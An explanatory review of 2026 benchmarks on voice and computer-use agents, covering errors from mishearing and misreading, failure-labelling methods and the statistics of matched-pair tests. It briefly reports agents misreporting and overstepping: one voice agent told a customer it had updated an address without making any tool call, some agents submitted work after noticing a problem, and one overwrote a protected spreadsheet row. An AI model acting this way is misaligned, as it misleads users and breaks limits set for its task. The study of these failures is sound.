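*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 100 recordings of real people that include pauses, fillers and changes of mind. In a typical correction, a person asks for a flight to New York and then immediately changes the destination to Boston. To succeed, a system had to make exactly the expected tool calls with the right values.

| System | Success on all recordings | Success on self-corrections | Tool calls made before the user finished |
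|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 16.9% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 17.9% |
| Transcribe-first (Whisper and GPT-4o) | 45% | 18% | not reported |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 41.6% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% | 23.2% |

Lin and colleagues call self-corrections one of the most consistent causes of failure, but GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live 2.5 did almost as well on them as on everything else. The samples are also tiny. Every self-correction score is a multiple of 1/17, so the best system apparently succeeded on 10 of 17 recordings and the worst on 3.

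An early tool call is sometimes harmless. If an agent searches for flights to New York and then searches again for Boston, the user loses nothing, although this test would fail the run for the extra call. Booking the New York flight would be a real error. The published rates don't separate harmless early calls from harmful ones.

One remedy is for the agent to keep listening while it speaks. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a system in which one part listens and says short holding phrases while a second part makes the tool calls. The second part has usually received the complete request by the time it makes a call, but the system often talks over users during their pauses.

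### What happens over a whole customer-service call?

In a real call, all three kinds of error can occur together. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks (114 retail, 114 telecoms and 50 airline). GPT-4.1 played the customer, and a speech generator voiced its words. An agent succeeded if it left the company's database in the correct state and told the customer what they needed to know.

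In the clean-audio version, the customers had American accents and never interrupted. The realistic version added varied accents, background noise, lost audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people.

| Agent | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. But it reasons before it answers and can take as long as it needs, whereas a voice agent has to reply promptly. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, completed 54% in text, only 3 points more than the best voice agent with clean audio. In telecoms, xAI's voice agent completed 58% of the tasks, compared with 34% for GPT-4.1 in text.

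None of these comparisons uses the same model in text and in voice, so the 34-point gap between GPT-5 and the best voice agent combines any loss from hearing with differences in reasoning ability. The drop in score from clean to realistic audio is a fairer measure of the effect of difficult listening conditions, because the agent stays the same.

Ray and colleagues also added each difficulty separately to the retail tasks. The table shows the change in success rate compared with clean audio, in percentage points.

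| Agent | Success with clean audio | Noise | Accents | Turn-taking | Everything together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | −4 | −1 | −11 | −15 |
| OpenAI | 71% | −4 | −11 | −14 | −26 |
| xAI | 48% | −2 | −18 | +4 | −10 |
| Average | 55% | −4 | −10 | −7 | −17 |

"Noise" here includes lost and muffled audio, and "turn-taking" includes interruptions, coughs and speech meant for someone else. With 114 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the noise effects and xAI's apparent gain from harder turn-taking could easily be chance, while xAI's 18-point loss from accents is less likely to be.

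A speech generator produced the accents, and synthetic voices can also differ in pace and clarity. Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative rather than definitive. In τ-Elicitation, the newer OpenAI and Google agents had gaps of 27 and 28 points between their best and worst caller voices. But if each of the five voices made about 40 calls, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 18 points. The two agents also did best with different voices.

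Agents that completed more tasks didn't necessarily handle the conversation better. xAI's agent completed the largest share of tasks, but with realistic audio it interrupted customers 84 times per 100 turns. OpenAI's agent rarely interrupted, but it ignored only 6% of the sounds that needed no response, such as a cough, an "mm-hmm" or a remark to somebody else.

### Were the failures really hearing errors?

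Two people examined 91 failed τ-Voice calls and labelled the first critical error in each. They chose the calls from two groups of tasks. In one group, two text models had succeeded but most voice agents failed even with clean audio. In the other, most voice agents succeeded with clean audio but failed with realistic audio.

| First critical error | Failed even with clean audio | Failed only with realistic audio |
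|---|---|---|
| Agent: logic | 13 | 16 |
| Agent: transcription | 10 | 16 |
| Agent: hallucination | 6 | 6 |
| Agent: unresponsive or out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated customer | 9 | 5 |

The most damaging transcription errors came at the start of a call, when customers had to identify themselves. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when customers spelled them letter by letter, and couldn't do anything else until they had the right account. Agents also made logical errors, such as completing one part of a request and forgetting the rest. In one hallucination, an agent said it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't made any tool call.

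Better hearing would therefore fix only some of these calls. It might even expose more logic errors, because an agent that can't find the customer's account never reaches the later steps where it could make them. The mix of transcription and logic errors also depends on the task. In τ-Elicitation, which needs little planning, reviewers attributed 42 of 81 agent failures to transcription and 16 to logic.

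### Why did noise make little difference in another test?

In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller losses from speech. They took 313 written conversations that each required a tool call and used speech generators to read the user's last request aloud. Three models lost between 1.8 and 4.8 points when they heard the request instead of reading it. The researchers tested only one of them, Qwen3-Omni, with added noise, and its accuracy fell modestly.

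This is consistent with τ-Voice, where noise alone lowered scores by only 4 points on average. The large gap between text and voice in τ-Voice has other causes. Laskar and colleagues compared each model with itself, not with a stronger reasoning model. They also supplied the earlier conversation as text, so a model had to hear only one request, while an agent in a full call has to hear many things correctly. If it had a 97% chance of getting each of ten essential details right, it would get all ten right only 74% of the time. Laskar and colleagues also gave partial credit for values close in meaning to the right one, while a customer database requires the exact email address.

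The noise was probably mild, too. The speech had about three times the power of the noise at the noisiest setting and about a hundred times at the quietest. Whisper made about the same number of errors at both settings, so even the noisiest recordings were fairly easy to understand.

Results for one model may not apply to another. ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench* (2026) tested 12 voice systems on 213 scenarios and found that the effects of accents and noise varied across systems, with average score drops of up to 0.314 on a 0-to-1 scale.

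Laskar and colleagues also examined requests that a model handled correctly in text but not in speech. The most common error was a wrong value in the tool call, which accounted for 57% of these failures for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. Gemini handled 229 of 1,878 requests (12%) correctly in text but not in speech, yet its average score was only 2.6 points lower in speech. It probably also got many requests right in speech but wrong in text, which suggests that some of the failures came from ordinary variation between runs rather than from mishearing.

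Transcribing the speech first did not consistently help or hurt in this study, changing the three models' scores by −1.5 to +0.9 points. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) did find that transcribe-first systems did better than models that process the speech directly, but even the best averaged only 60.6% at filling in the values of English tool calls.

### Does the agent ask when it can't hear?

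In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask about words they can't hear. They paired recordings with questions and covered the word that gave the answer with noise. In one recording, a speaker says that Boston is her favourite city, and noise replaces "Boston". They also made answerable versions in which noise covered a word that wasn't needed for the answer.

A model scored 1 for asking about the missing information, 0.5 for simply declining and 0 for anything else. The table gives average scores as percentages for four of the seven models.

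| Model | Short conversations: correct when answerable | Short conversations: asking score | Longer recordings: correct when answerable | Longer recordings: asking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 25.4% | 43.8% | 36.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2% | 6.2% | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3% | 1.0% | 53.5% | 5.4% |

The half marks make these scores hard to interpret. The models were listening to recordings of other people and couldn't ask the speaker to repeat anything, so "the recording doesn't say" seems a good reply. But even if every point came from such replies, Qwen2.5-Omni would have asked or declined in only 2% of the short conversations, and Gemini 2.5 in about 22% of the longer recordings. In the Boston example, models named other cities.

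Covering a longer stretch of sound around the missing word improved most models' combined scores for answering and asking. Huang and colleagues conclude that models often miss a brief gap. Telling the models to transcribe the recording before answering did not consistently help. All seven models are now fairly old.

### Does asking fix the error?

After asking a clarifying question, an agent can still mishear the repeated number, or hear it correctly and submit the old one. Ivry and colleagues count a recovery as complete only when the agent uses the new information to continue the task. If the agent has already placed the wrong order, they count the task as a failure, even if it later cancels that order and places the right one.

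τ-Elicitation followed this process to the final database entry. The first value that gpt-realtime-2 recorded, at its highest reasoning setting, was wrong 69% of the time. It checked 66% of those wrong values, by reading them back or asking for a spelling, but it also checked 50% of the correct ones. It therefore had only a weak sense of when it had misheard. Grok checked nearly everything.

Even when agents checked a wrong value, they ended up with the right one only 24 to 37% of the time, depending on the system. Ray and Barres report that agents often repeated the original error or invented a replacement. Agents recovered the right value 10% of the time with no check, about 25% with either a read-back or a spelling, and 35% with both. Since the agents chose when to check, these figures don't show how much each method helps.

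Better evidence comes from a controlled comparison in which some agents were instructed to ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back to them, correct it and get confirmation before submitting. These instructions raised success under the strict standard by 14 to 31 points and made each call 21 to 28 seconds longer. Even with the instructions and a caller who never lost patience, the agents succeeded on only 37 to 54% of tasks.

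### How much of a request gets through?

*Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that, unlike word error rate, depends on how much each detail matters to the task. It applies to systems that turn speech into text for a separate computer-use agent. The researchers adapted 60 command-line tasks and 351 OSWorld tasks, and people recorded 31.8 hours of spoken versions of the instructions.

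Each original task has a grader that scores the agent's work. Let I be all the details in the instruction that affect the score, R the details that survive transcription, and F the conditions that transcription can't affect. If v is the grader's score when a given set of conditions is met, the share of the task's value that survives is

N = [v(F ∪ R) − v(F)] / [v(F ∪ I) − v(F)].

Suppose a grader gives the courier assistant 60 points for the right address and 40 for choosing the cheapest service. The address earns points only if both the number and the street are right. If the transcript's only error is changing "fifteen" to "fifty", two of the three details, the street and the service, are still right, but the assistant scores only 40%.

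Chiba and colleagues compared this measure with task success on 50 command-line tasks under ten conditions. It correlated with success at 0.47, compared with 0.22 for word error rate. That is a clear improvement, but it accounts for only about 22% of the variation in success. The agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to speech. The researchers used synthetic speech for these runs to limit the cost.

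The agent's success rate depended heavily on the choice of recogniser. Across all 60 command-line tasks, the agent succeeded 36.4% of the time when it received the spoken wording as text, 40.8% with Gemini's transcripts, and 24.2% with transcripts from Parakeet, a dedicated speech recogniser. In the OSWorld runs, which used the human recordings, an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 61.8% of the time with text and 55.4 to 59.3% with speech.

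Better transcripts did not always lead to more completed tasks. When a language model corrected Parakeet's transcripts using information from the agent's workspace, average N on the 50 tasks rose from 7.7% to 23.2%, but the success rate stayed at about 22.7%. On 15 tasks chosen beforehand because their workspaces contained the most relevant information, the success rate rose from 40.6% to 52.5%, so it must have fallen by about 5 points on the other 35. That drop could be due to chance, because the agent attempted each task only three times under each condition.

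## How often is misreading the cause when an agent fails?

A computer-use agent may read a screen hundreds of times during one task, so even a rare misreading can matter. Let p be the chance that the agent misreads something important at a given step, r the share of those misreadings that it repairs, and n the number of steps. If the steps are independent of each other, the chance of finishing without an unrepaired misreading is

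(1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, gives a realistic value for n. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps on these tasks, while about 30 is typical for the original OSWorld. With p at 1%, the chances are as follows.

| Steps | No misreadings repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% |
| 318 | 4% | 73% |

Repairing nine in ten misreadings would make a 318-step task about as safe as a 30-step task with no repairs.

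Real steps aren't independent, though. Misreadings tend to cluster, because an agent that can't make out a tiny digit will probably misread it every time it appears. Suppose one task in ten carries a 10% risk at every step and the other nine carry no risk. The average risk is still 1%, but 90% of the 318-step tasks would be free of misreadings, compared with 4% if steps were independent. The chance of fixing an error also depends on earlier steps, since an error is harder to notice once later screens repeat it.

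The formula can also be used to estimate an error rate from a completion rate. In the runs that averaged 318 steps, Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks. If independent errors caused all of its failures, it made an unrepaired error of some kind on about 0.6% of steps. Misreadings can't be more common than errors of all kinds, so the 4% in the table is too high for this agent.

Agents do worse on longer tasks, which could be because misreadings add up, reasoning errors add up, or both. To separate the two causes, researchers have to go through failed runs and label what went wrong.

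### Two ways to label a failed run

Sun and colleagues had three people read each of the 1,019 runs in OSReward, 57% of which had failed. A failed run could get several labels, one for each kind of error that contributed to the failure. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 204 failed OSWorld runs a single label. Their annotators traced each failure back to the earliest step that introduced a new error leading to it.

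The two studies also divide errors differently.

| What went wrong | Label in OSReward | Label in CUADebug |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread or invented something on the screen | Perception | Perception |
| It knew the target but clicked the wrong place | Action | Grounding and interaction |
| It followed a bad plan | Reasoning and planning | Reasoning and control |
| It forgot something it had read earlier | Memory | Reasoning and control |
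| The software or the test setup got in the way | Severe cases removed before labelling | External or system |

Sun and colleagues found reasoning or planning errors in 86% of the failed runs. Many of those runs may also contain a misreading, so we can't tell from this figure how common misreading was. But at most 14% of the failures can be due to misreading without a reasoning or planning error.

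In CUADebug, the first error was in reasoning or control in 110 of the 204 failures (54%). The other 94 include misreading, locating errors, system problems and a few unclassified cases, so misreading started less than 46% of the failures. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 144 of the failed runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 produced 30 each, so the overall percentages mostly describe one model.

The 86% and the 54% can both be right because OSReward and CUADebug label failures differently. Suppose the courier assistant misreads the house number and later skips the final check that would have caught it. OSReward would give the run both a perception label and a reasoning label, while CUADebug would give it only the perception label because the misreading came first.

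### One reading error in 1,287 steps

The best evidence that misreading is rare comes from *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has 557 tasks in simulated copies of 17 popular phone apps. Some tasks require the agent to read numbers and then count, add, compare or filter them, so the agent could fail by misreading a number or by using it incorrectly.

To find out which, the researchers compared what the agent read with what the screen showed, at every step of the failed numerical tasks in one app. They did this by hand, because a model that misreads screens can't reliably judge whether another model has misread one. They chose JD, a Chinese shopping app, because it is full of prices, discounts and ratings.

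| Agent | Numerical tasks failed | Steps checked | Reading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 27 | 284 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 27 | 443 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 of 27 | 560 | 1 |

At most one of these 62 failures involved a misread value. If these agents often misread numbers, more of the failures should have involved it.

The conditions were favourable, however. The simulated apps had no changing advertisements or slow-loading pages. The software also marked the screen elements with numbers for these three agents, so they could pick an element by number instead of estimating its position. Feng and colleagues note that they audited only one app and that weaker agents may misread more. Even one misreading per 1,287 steps would affect about 22% of 318-step tasks if the errors were independent and the agent corrected none of them.

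The audit also defines a reading error as a difference between a displayed value and the value the agent took from it. This definition excludes values the agent never brought into view. In one Amazon task, the agent had to add up the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. The correct total was 3,118.98, and every agent that gave a total gave a lower one, such as 1,698.98 or 2,868.98. The researchers conclude that the agents decided before they had gone through the whole list.

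An agent that mistakes the visible part of a cart for the whole cart has also misread the screen, even if it read every visible price correctly. Feng and colleagues name incomplete searching as one of three main reasons why no agent solved 159 of the tasks, but they don't count how many of those tasks it explains.

### When the agent has to watch a video

Agents misread more when part of the evidence is in a video. In *EGOUSEBENCH*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shop or find tutorials online for a person wearing a camera. For example, the person might ask for more of the tortillas they are using, and the camera might show only part of the package.

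The researchers made three versions of 200 tasks, keeping the websites and final goals the same across versions. In the screen-only version, the agent got the final requirements in writing. In the other two, it had to work them out from the person's requests and a first-person video, which it received either before it started or in stages while it worked. Six models averaged 86.1% success on the screen-only version, 64.2% with the whole video in advance and 63.4% with the video in stages.

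Another language model then labelled the failures of four of these models. It recorded a perception error when an agent acted on a visual detail that contradicted video frames the agent had already received. This table combines the two video versions.

| Model | Screen only: perception errors | Video: perception errors | Share of labelled video failures | Per 100 video runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
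| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 of 4 | 4 of 35 | 11% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 9 | 23 of 105 | 22% | 5.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 30 | 20 of 194 | 10% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 of 39 | 19 of 188 | 10% | 4.8 |
| All four | 0 of 82 | 66 of 522 | 13% | 4.1 |

The zero perception errors in the screen-only version are weak evidence that the agents read screens correctly. An error counted as a perception error only if it contradicted a video frame, and this version had no video. If an agent misread a product page and chose the wrong product, the error would probably count as choosing an item that didn't match the request, a category that covers 74 of the 82 labelled failures. The agents also received each page's accessibility tree, so they didn't have to rely on the screenshot alone.

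The share of failures attributed to misreading is a poor measure of how accurately a model reads its inputs, as the last two columns show. Misreading makes up about a tenth of the labelled failures for both Terra and Kimi, but Kimi misread something in five times as many runs. The two shares are similar because Terra also made far fewer errors of other kinds.

The 13% may be too low, because it leaves out unsupported guesses. Another 194 of the video failures (37%) are classed as "intent" errors, which include choosing one of several possible objects without enough evidence, but also following an outdated request. If every intent error counted as a misreading, the share would rise to 50%.

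Some unsupported guesses turn out to be correct, so they don't appear among the failures. In one task, the person asked for the candy right next to a blue bag, which had a different candy on each side. Terra asked which one. Three other agents picked the correct candy without asking, and the test scored all four runs as successes. Chen and colleagues also audited 78 successful runs and found that in 69, the agent made its final choice while the request was still ambiguous.

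Comparing failure rates between versions avoids the labels. The four models failed 130 of 800 runs with written requirements and 336 of 800 with the whole video in advance, so about three fifths of the video failures came from the change of version. But the video version also had ambiguous and changing requests, so the extra failures weren't all misreadings.

A smaller experiment isolates the problem better. On 30 tasks where the scene changed, the researchers gave three models the video plus an alert and a correct written description of the new scene. Failures fell from 44 to 38 of 90 runs, a drop of 14%. This is close to the 13% from the labels, but a difference of six runs could easily be chance. The descriptions also caused some errors, as when DeepSeek selected an object that had just come into view instead of the one the person wanted.

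### When the answer isn't on the current screen

In long office tasks, the agent often needs information that it saw much earlier or has never been shown. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes many such tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts in an inbox, charges in a bank account and personal details from an old report. A new email can change the task while the agent is working.

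The best result in June 2026 came from Claude Opus 4.8, which fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 54.8%. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and the partial score gives credit for individual ones, so an agent can do most of a task and still fail it because of one wrong field. Newer models may have passed both figures.

The researchers tagged the tasks with ten kinds of challenge, such as precise visual work, conflicting sources and information that the agent has to infer. A low score on tasks with a particular tag doesn't prove that the challenge caused the failures, because the agent may have failed before reaching it. For three models, they therefore gave each run one of three labels for each challenge it contained:

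- **Handled:** the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it.
- **Blocked:** the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached the challenge, failed for another reason or found a shortcut around it.

They conclude that all the agents are weak at recovering and maintaining hidden state, meaning facts about the task that the instructions don't give directly. The agents had most trouble inferring unstated facts, keeping track of many items, settling conflicts between sources and noticing changes. In a purchasing task, a chat message replaced an earlier rule while the agent was handling another request, and the agent kept following the old rule.

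The new rule wasn't on the current screen, so the agent needed to check the chat again. Whether its failure counts as misreading depends on what it did with the message. It may never have opened the message, which is a failure to look, or it may have opened the message and then forgotten it, which is a failure of memory.

GPT-5.5 did slightly better on tasks that required precise visual work than it did overall, with partial scores of 51.2% and 49.5%. Opus 4.7 did somewhat worse on these tasks, scoring 43.9% compared with about 49% overall. GPT-5.5 also spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and programming interfaces, which gave it fewer chances to misread the screen. But this approach can cause other errors, as in the purchasing task, where GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row.

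Other results suggest that perception still matters. Among tasks that would take a skilled person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to demands that people barely notice, such as closing a moving pop-up or checking an edited video by eye. The percentages match 1 and 4 out of 9, so this group may contain as few as nine tasks.

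The results also suggest that a repair rate of nine in ten is optimistic. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing errors. The researchers also saw agents notice a problem and submit the work anyway, so the low share may not simply mean that there was little to repair.

### How far can the labels be trusted?

People don't always agree about why a run failed. In CUADebug, two annotators separately labeled all 204 runs before discussing them. They agreed on the broad category in 94.6% of cases and on the exact step in 85.8%. Both seem to have started from a model's proposed diagnosis, which may have made their answers more alike.

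It can be unclear whether a run failed at all. Sun and colleagues collected 284 hard cases, mostly runs where their three annotators disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded. The annotators must therefore have disagreed on at least one run in seven.

Automatic labels are much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues built a debugging program that inspects selected steps of a failed run and names the cause. Using three different models in turn, it matched the human category in 109, 109 and 115 of the 204 runs. A program that always answered "reasoning and control" would have matched in 110. The debugger found the exact step in 25 to 29% of the 144 Claude runs.

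Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that even a high score can be misleading on three benchmarks that test whether a model can name the step or agent responsible for a failure. In one set, the benchmark's builders had inserted an error into each of 311 text-game runs. A simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1 found it 58.8% of the time.

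A classifier that reads one step can't check it against the rest of the run, so a perfect score here doesn't require working out what went wrong. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the faulty step. The models had learned to look for where the written reasoning stopped.

The models did not do well on natural failures either. In a second benchmark, GPT-4.1 picked the annotated step in 54.5% of 55 such cases. Some of its other answers may also have been reasonable, because the scoring marks a different but equally valid step as wrong. The audit covers text agents and some video agents, so its figures don't apply directly to computer-use agents.

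The EgoUseBench counts should be read with caution because a model assigned all but 22 of the 604 labels. Another 203 failures had no label, including 37% of the screen-only failures and 23% of the video failures, so the missing labels could affect the comparison between the two settings.

### The first error and the decisive one

Even a correct label may not identify the error that determined the outcome. In the courier example, the agent might misread the address at step 10 and then ignore a clear warning about it at step 200, when heeding the warning would have saved the order. An annotator who looks for the earliest error will blame perception, while one who looks for the last chance to recover will blame reasoning.

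To test how much the first error mattered, Zhang and colleagues restarted the 144 failed Claude runs one step before that error. Without a diagnosis, the agent succeeded in 20 of them. Restarting was the only change in those runs, so their original failures were partly due to chance.

When the agent also received the human annotators' diagnosis and suggested correction, it succeeded in 46 runs. A judge model found that the agent had fixed the original error in 75 runs, so at least 29 of those runs failed despite the fix. The researchers didn't report these results separately for misreadings, which may be easier or harder to fix than bad plans.

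### Which tasks make misreading common?

Misreading often causes failure when a task depends on an exact detail that the agent gets only through sound. In τ-Voice, the first critical error was in transcription in 26 of 91 failed calls. Misreading is also more common with video, because the camera may show only part of an object and the agent has to connect what it sees with a vague request.

A capable agent rarely misreads a displayed value when the text is sharp and it has marked elements or an accessibility tree to help it. Most failures then come from choosing the wrong item, losing track of a requirement or stopping the search too soon. An agent that stops too soon can still be wrong about what is there. Moving pop-ups and unlabelled icons remove some of these advantages, so the shopping app result shouldn't be applied to every screen.

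These shares will also change as agents improve. Suppose misreading causes 13 of every 100 failures, and a new model misreads as often as before but makes half as many errors of every other kind. Misreading would then account for 23% of its failures.

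## How should a test be built to reveal misreading?

Suppose two courier assistants each place 80 of 100 orders correctly. One mishears 20 house numbers, and the other hears every number but picks the wrong delivery service 20 times. Their success rates don't show that only the first needs better hearing. They also don't distinguish an assistant that heard a number from one that missed it and guessed correctly.

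Labelling failures afterwards helps only partly, because the result depends on the labelling rule. *Seeing with You* (2026), for example, instructs its judge model to label a failure "perception" whenever a misreading caused the later mistakes, even if the reasoning also failed. That rule can't show whether the tested model would have succeeded with the right facts. A tester can find out by changing the input.

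### One pair of each kind

The courier example gives a matched pair for each of the three kinds of change. The original recording always contains a clear "fifteen".

| Kind of change | Changed recording | To pass, the assistant must |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving | Faint traffic noise behind an audible "fifteen" | Order for number 15 both times |
| Evidence removal | Silence in place of "fifteen" | Order for 15 the first time and ask for the number the second time |
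| Answer-altering | "Sixteen" in place of "fifteen" | Order for 15 the first time and 16 the second time |

For answer-preserving pairs, the tester needs changes that leave the evidence intact. In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) flipped the diagrams in geometry problems, renamed points and added irrelevant elements. They avoided blur and similar effects because a model may react to the odd appearance. One of their scores, consistency, is the share of cases in which a model gives the same answer to two versions of a diagram. A model that answers "40 degrees" to everything gets a perfect consistency score, so a tester should report accuracy too.

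Evidence removal needs a score for each version. In the test with noise over words such as "Boston", Huang and colleagues combined accuracy on the answerable recordings, C, with the asking score on the others, R, as

2CR / (C + R).

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. Qwen2.5-Omni's 77.3% and 1.0% on the short conversations have an ordinary average of 39% but a harmonic mean of 2%.

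A tester can also report recall, the share of unanswerable cases that the model declined, and precision, the share of its refusals that were justified. Zhang and colleagues found that no model scored above 55% on both in the test with furniture hiding the target. The reason for a refusal also matters, and *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines it separately from the refusal itself. For example, an assistant that declines by saying it can't place orders hasn't noticed that the number is missing.

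*Dr. No* (2026) describes a benchmark, MM-UPD, in which some "unanswerable" questions leave the correct answer out of the options. The picture still contains everything the model needs, so the model has to read it correctly to reject all the options. These questions therefore don't test whether a model notices that evidence is missing.

For answer-altering pairs, the tester should record which wrong answer the model gives. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 197 pairs from Vo and colleagues' altered pictures of familiar things. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model counted correctly in 138 ordinary pictures but only 6 edited ones. It repeated its original answer on 131 of the edited copies of those 138 pictures. As in CounterCount, such errors suggest that the model relied on what it expected to see, not that it counted poorly.

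Making such pairs is fairly cheap. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), a model looked for a wrong answer option that one local edit to the picture could make true, and rejected edits that were too small to see or left two plausible answers. An image editor then completed 4,396 of 5,079 attempts for about 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan per picture. Completed edits can still be bad, so people have to check them. For questions about left and right, the tester can mirror the picture, as in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where accuracy was similar on both versions. Mirroring doesn't suit screenshots, because it reverses the text.

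### What happens if a test uses only one kind

For example, a tester might have 100 photographs of bananas, 95 yellow and 5 green, and ask the model "What colour is the banana?" about each one. The tester dims the light to make the answer-preserving version, covers the banana to remove the evidence, and turns yellow bananas green and green ones yellow to make the answer-altering version.

| Model | Dimmed: both answers right | Covered: declines | Recoloured: both answers right |
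|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yellow" | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Always declines | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads the colour and knows when it can't | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that always answers "yellow" scores very well on the dimmed photographs without using the picture. A model that always declines to answer gets full marks on the covered photographs if the tester ignores the originals. Neither model can get both photographs in a recoloured pair right, because one shows a yellow banana and the other a green one. Asking the questions without pictures would also reveal that the first model doesn't use them.

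It is better to report the three columns separately, because averaging them would give the two useless models scores of about 32% and 33%, which could look like partial skill.

### Counting 400 pairs

Suppose a tester runs a model on 400 answer-preserving pairs, with these invented results.

| | Right in changed version | Wrong in changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Right in original | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong in original | 20 | 30 |

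The model got 350 of 400 originals right (87.5%) and 320 of 400 changed versions (80%), a drop of 7.5 points. Relative robustness, the measure used for Distract-Bench, divides the second accuracy by the first:

80 / 87.5 = 0.91.

Retention is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct:

300 / 350 = 86%.

Relative robustness is higher because the 20 answers that went from wrong to right offset some of the losses. The two accuracies alone can't show this offset. If the model had lost 30 correct answers and gained none, it would still have scored 87.5% and 80%, but its retention would have been 91%.

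McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the drop. It uses only the pairs with different results in the two versions, since the other 330 don't favour either one. Let b be the number right only in the original and c the number right only in the changed version. As *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives it, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 20)² / 70 = 12.9.

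If the change made no difference, the 70 pairs would split about evenly. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 about one time in 20 and reach 12.9 about three times in 10,000.

The formula is an approximation that works poorly when few pairs differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has an example with 8 differences in one direction and 1 in the other. The approximation gives a probability of about 0.02, while the exact test, which treats each difference as a coin toss, gives 0.04.

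The tester should also give a range for the drop, because a small probability doesn't mean a large effect. Here the standard error is about 2.1 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 3 to 12 points. Without pairing, the standard error would be 2.6 points.

### Running the originals twice

Some of the 50 lost answers might have changed even if the tester had run the same recording again, because many models choose their words partly at random. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't always prevent this, because the results can depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time, as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out.

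Results can vary widely when the same test is repeated. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), between 0 and 25% of a model's answers differed when researchers repeated identical text prompts. In *ARIA* (2026), an agent that tests car entertainment systems ran six scenarios five times each, and three of them gave the same outcome every time. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict, so a tester should record those runs separately from wrong answers.

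Suppose the tester runs the 400 originals a second time. Of the 350 right answers, 20 turn wrong, and 20 of the 50 wrong answers turn right. Accuracy is still 87.5%, but retention is 330/350, or 94%, even though the input hasn't changed. The traffic noise therefore accounts for only about 30 of the 50 right answers lost when it was added. McNemar's test still applies, because random variation should produce roughly equal numbers of losses and gains.

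Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If q is the model's chance of getting a particular case right, the variance of a single result is

Var(q) + average of q(1 − q).

The first term, data noise, comes from the choice of cases, since some are harder than others. The second, prediction noise, comes from the model giving different answers to the same case. Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces only prediction noise. A tester who runs 20 recordings 50 times each will measure the model's performance on those recordings well, but will still learn little about how it handles other callers.

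Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models would have to differ by about 11 points to give a clear result without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same arithmetic applies when testing one model on two versions of a recording.

Each run of an agent must also begin from the same state. Before every task in their simulated phone apps, Feng and colleagues cleared the app, restored its data and erased the agent's history. Otherwise, an order placed in one run could affect the next. Once a run starts, the software should keep running while the agent thinks, or the test will miss actions that are out of date by the time the agent takes them.

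### Replacing the picture or sound with a correct description

Matched pairs show that a change in the input matters, but not whether the model misread the input or misused what it read. To find out, the tester can replace the picture or recording with an accurate written description and leave the rest of the task alone. If a model gets 60% of cases right from screenshots and 85% from descriptions, better reading might raise its score by up to 25 points. The 15% of cases it gets wrong even with descriptions fail for some other reason.

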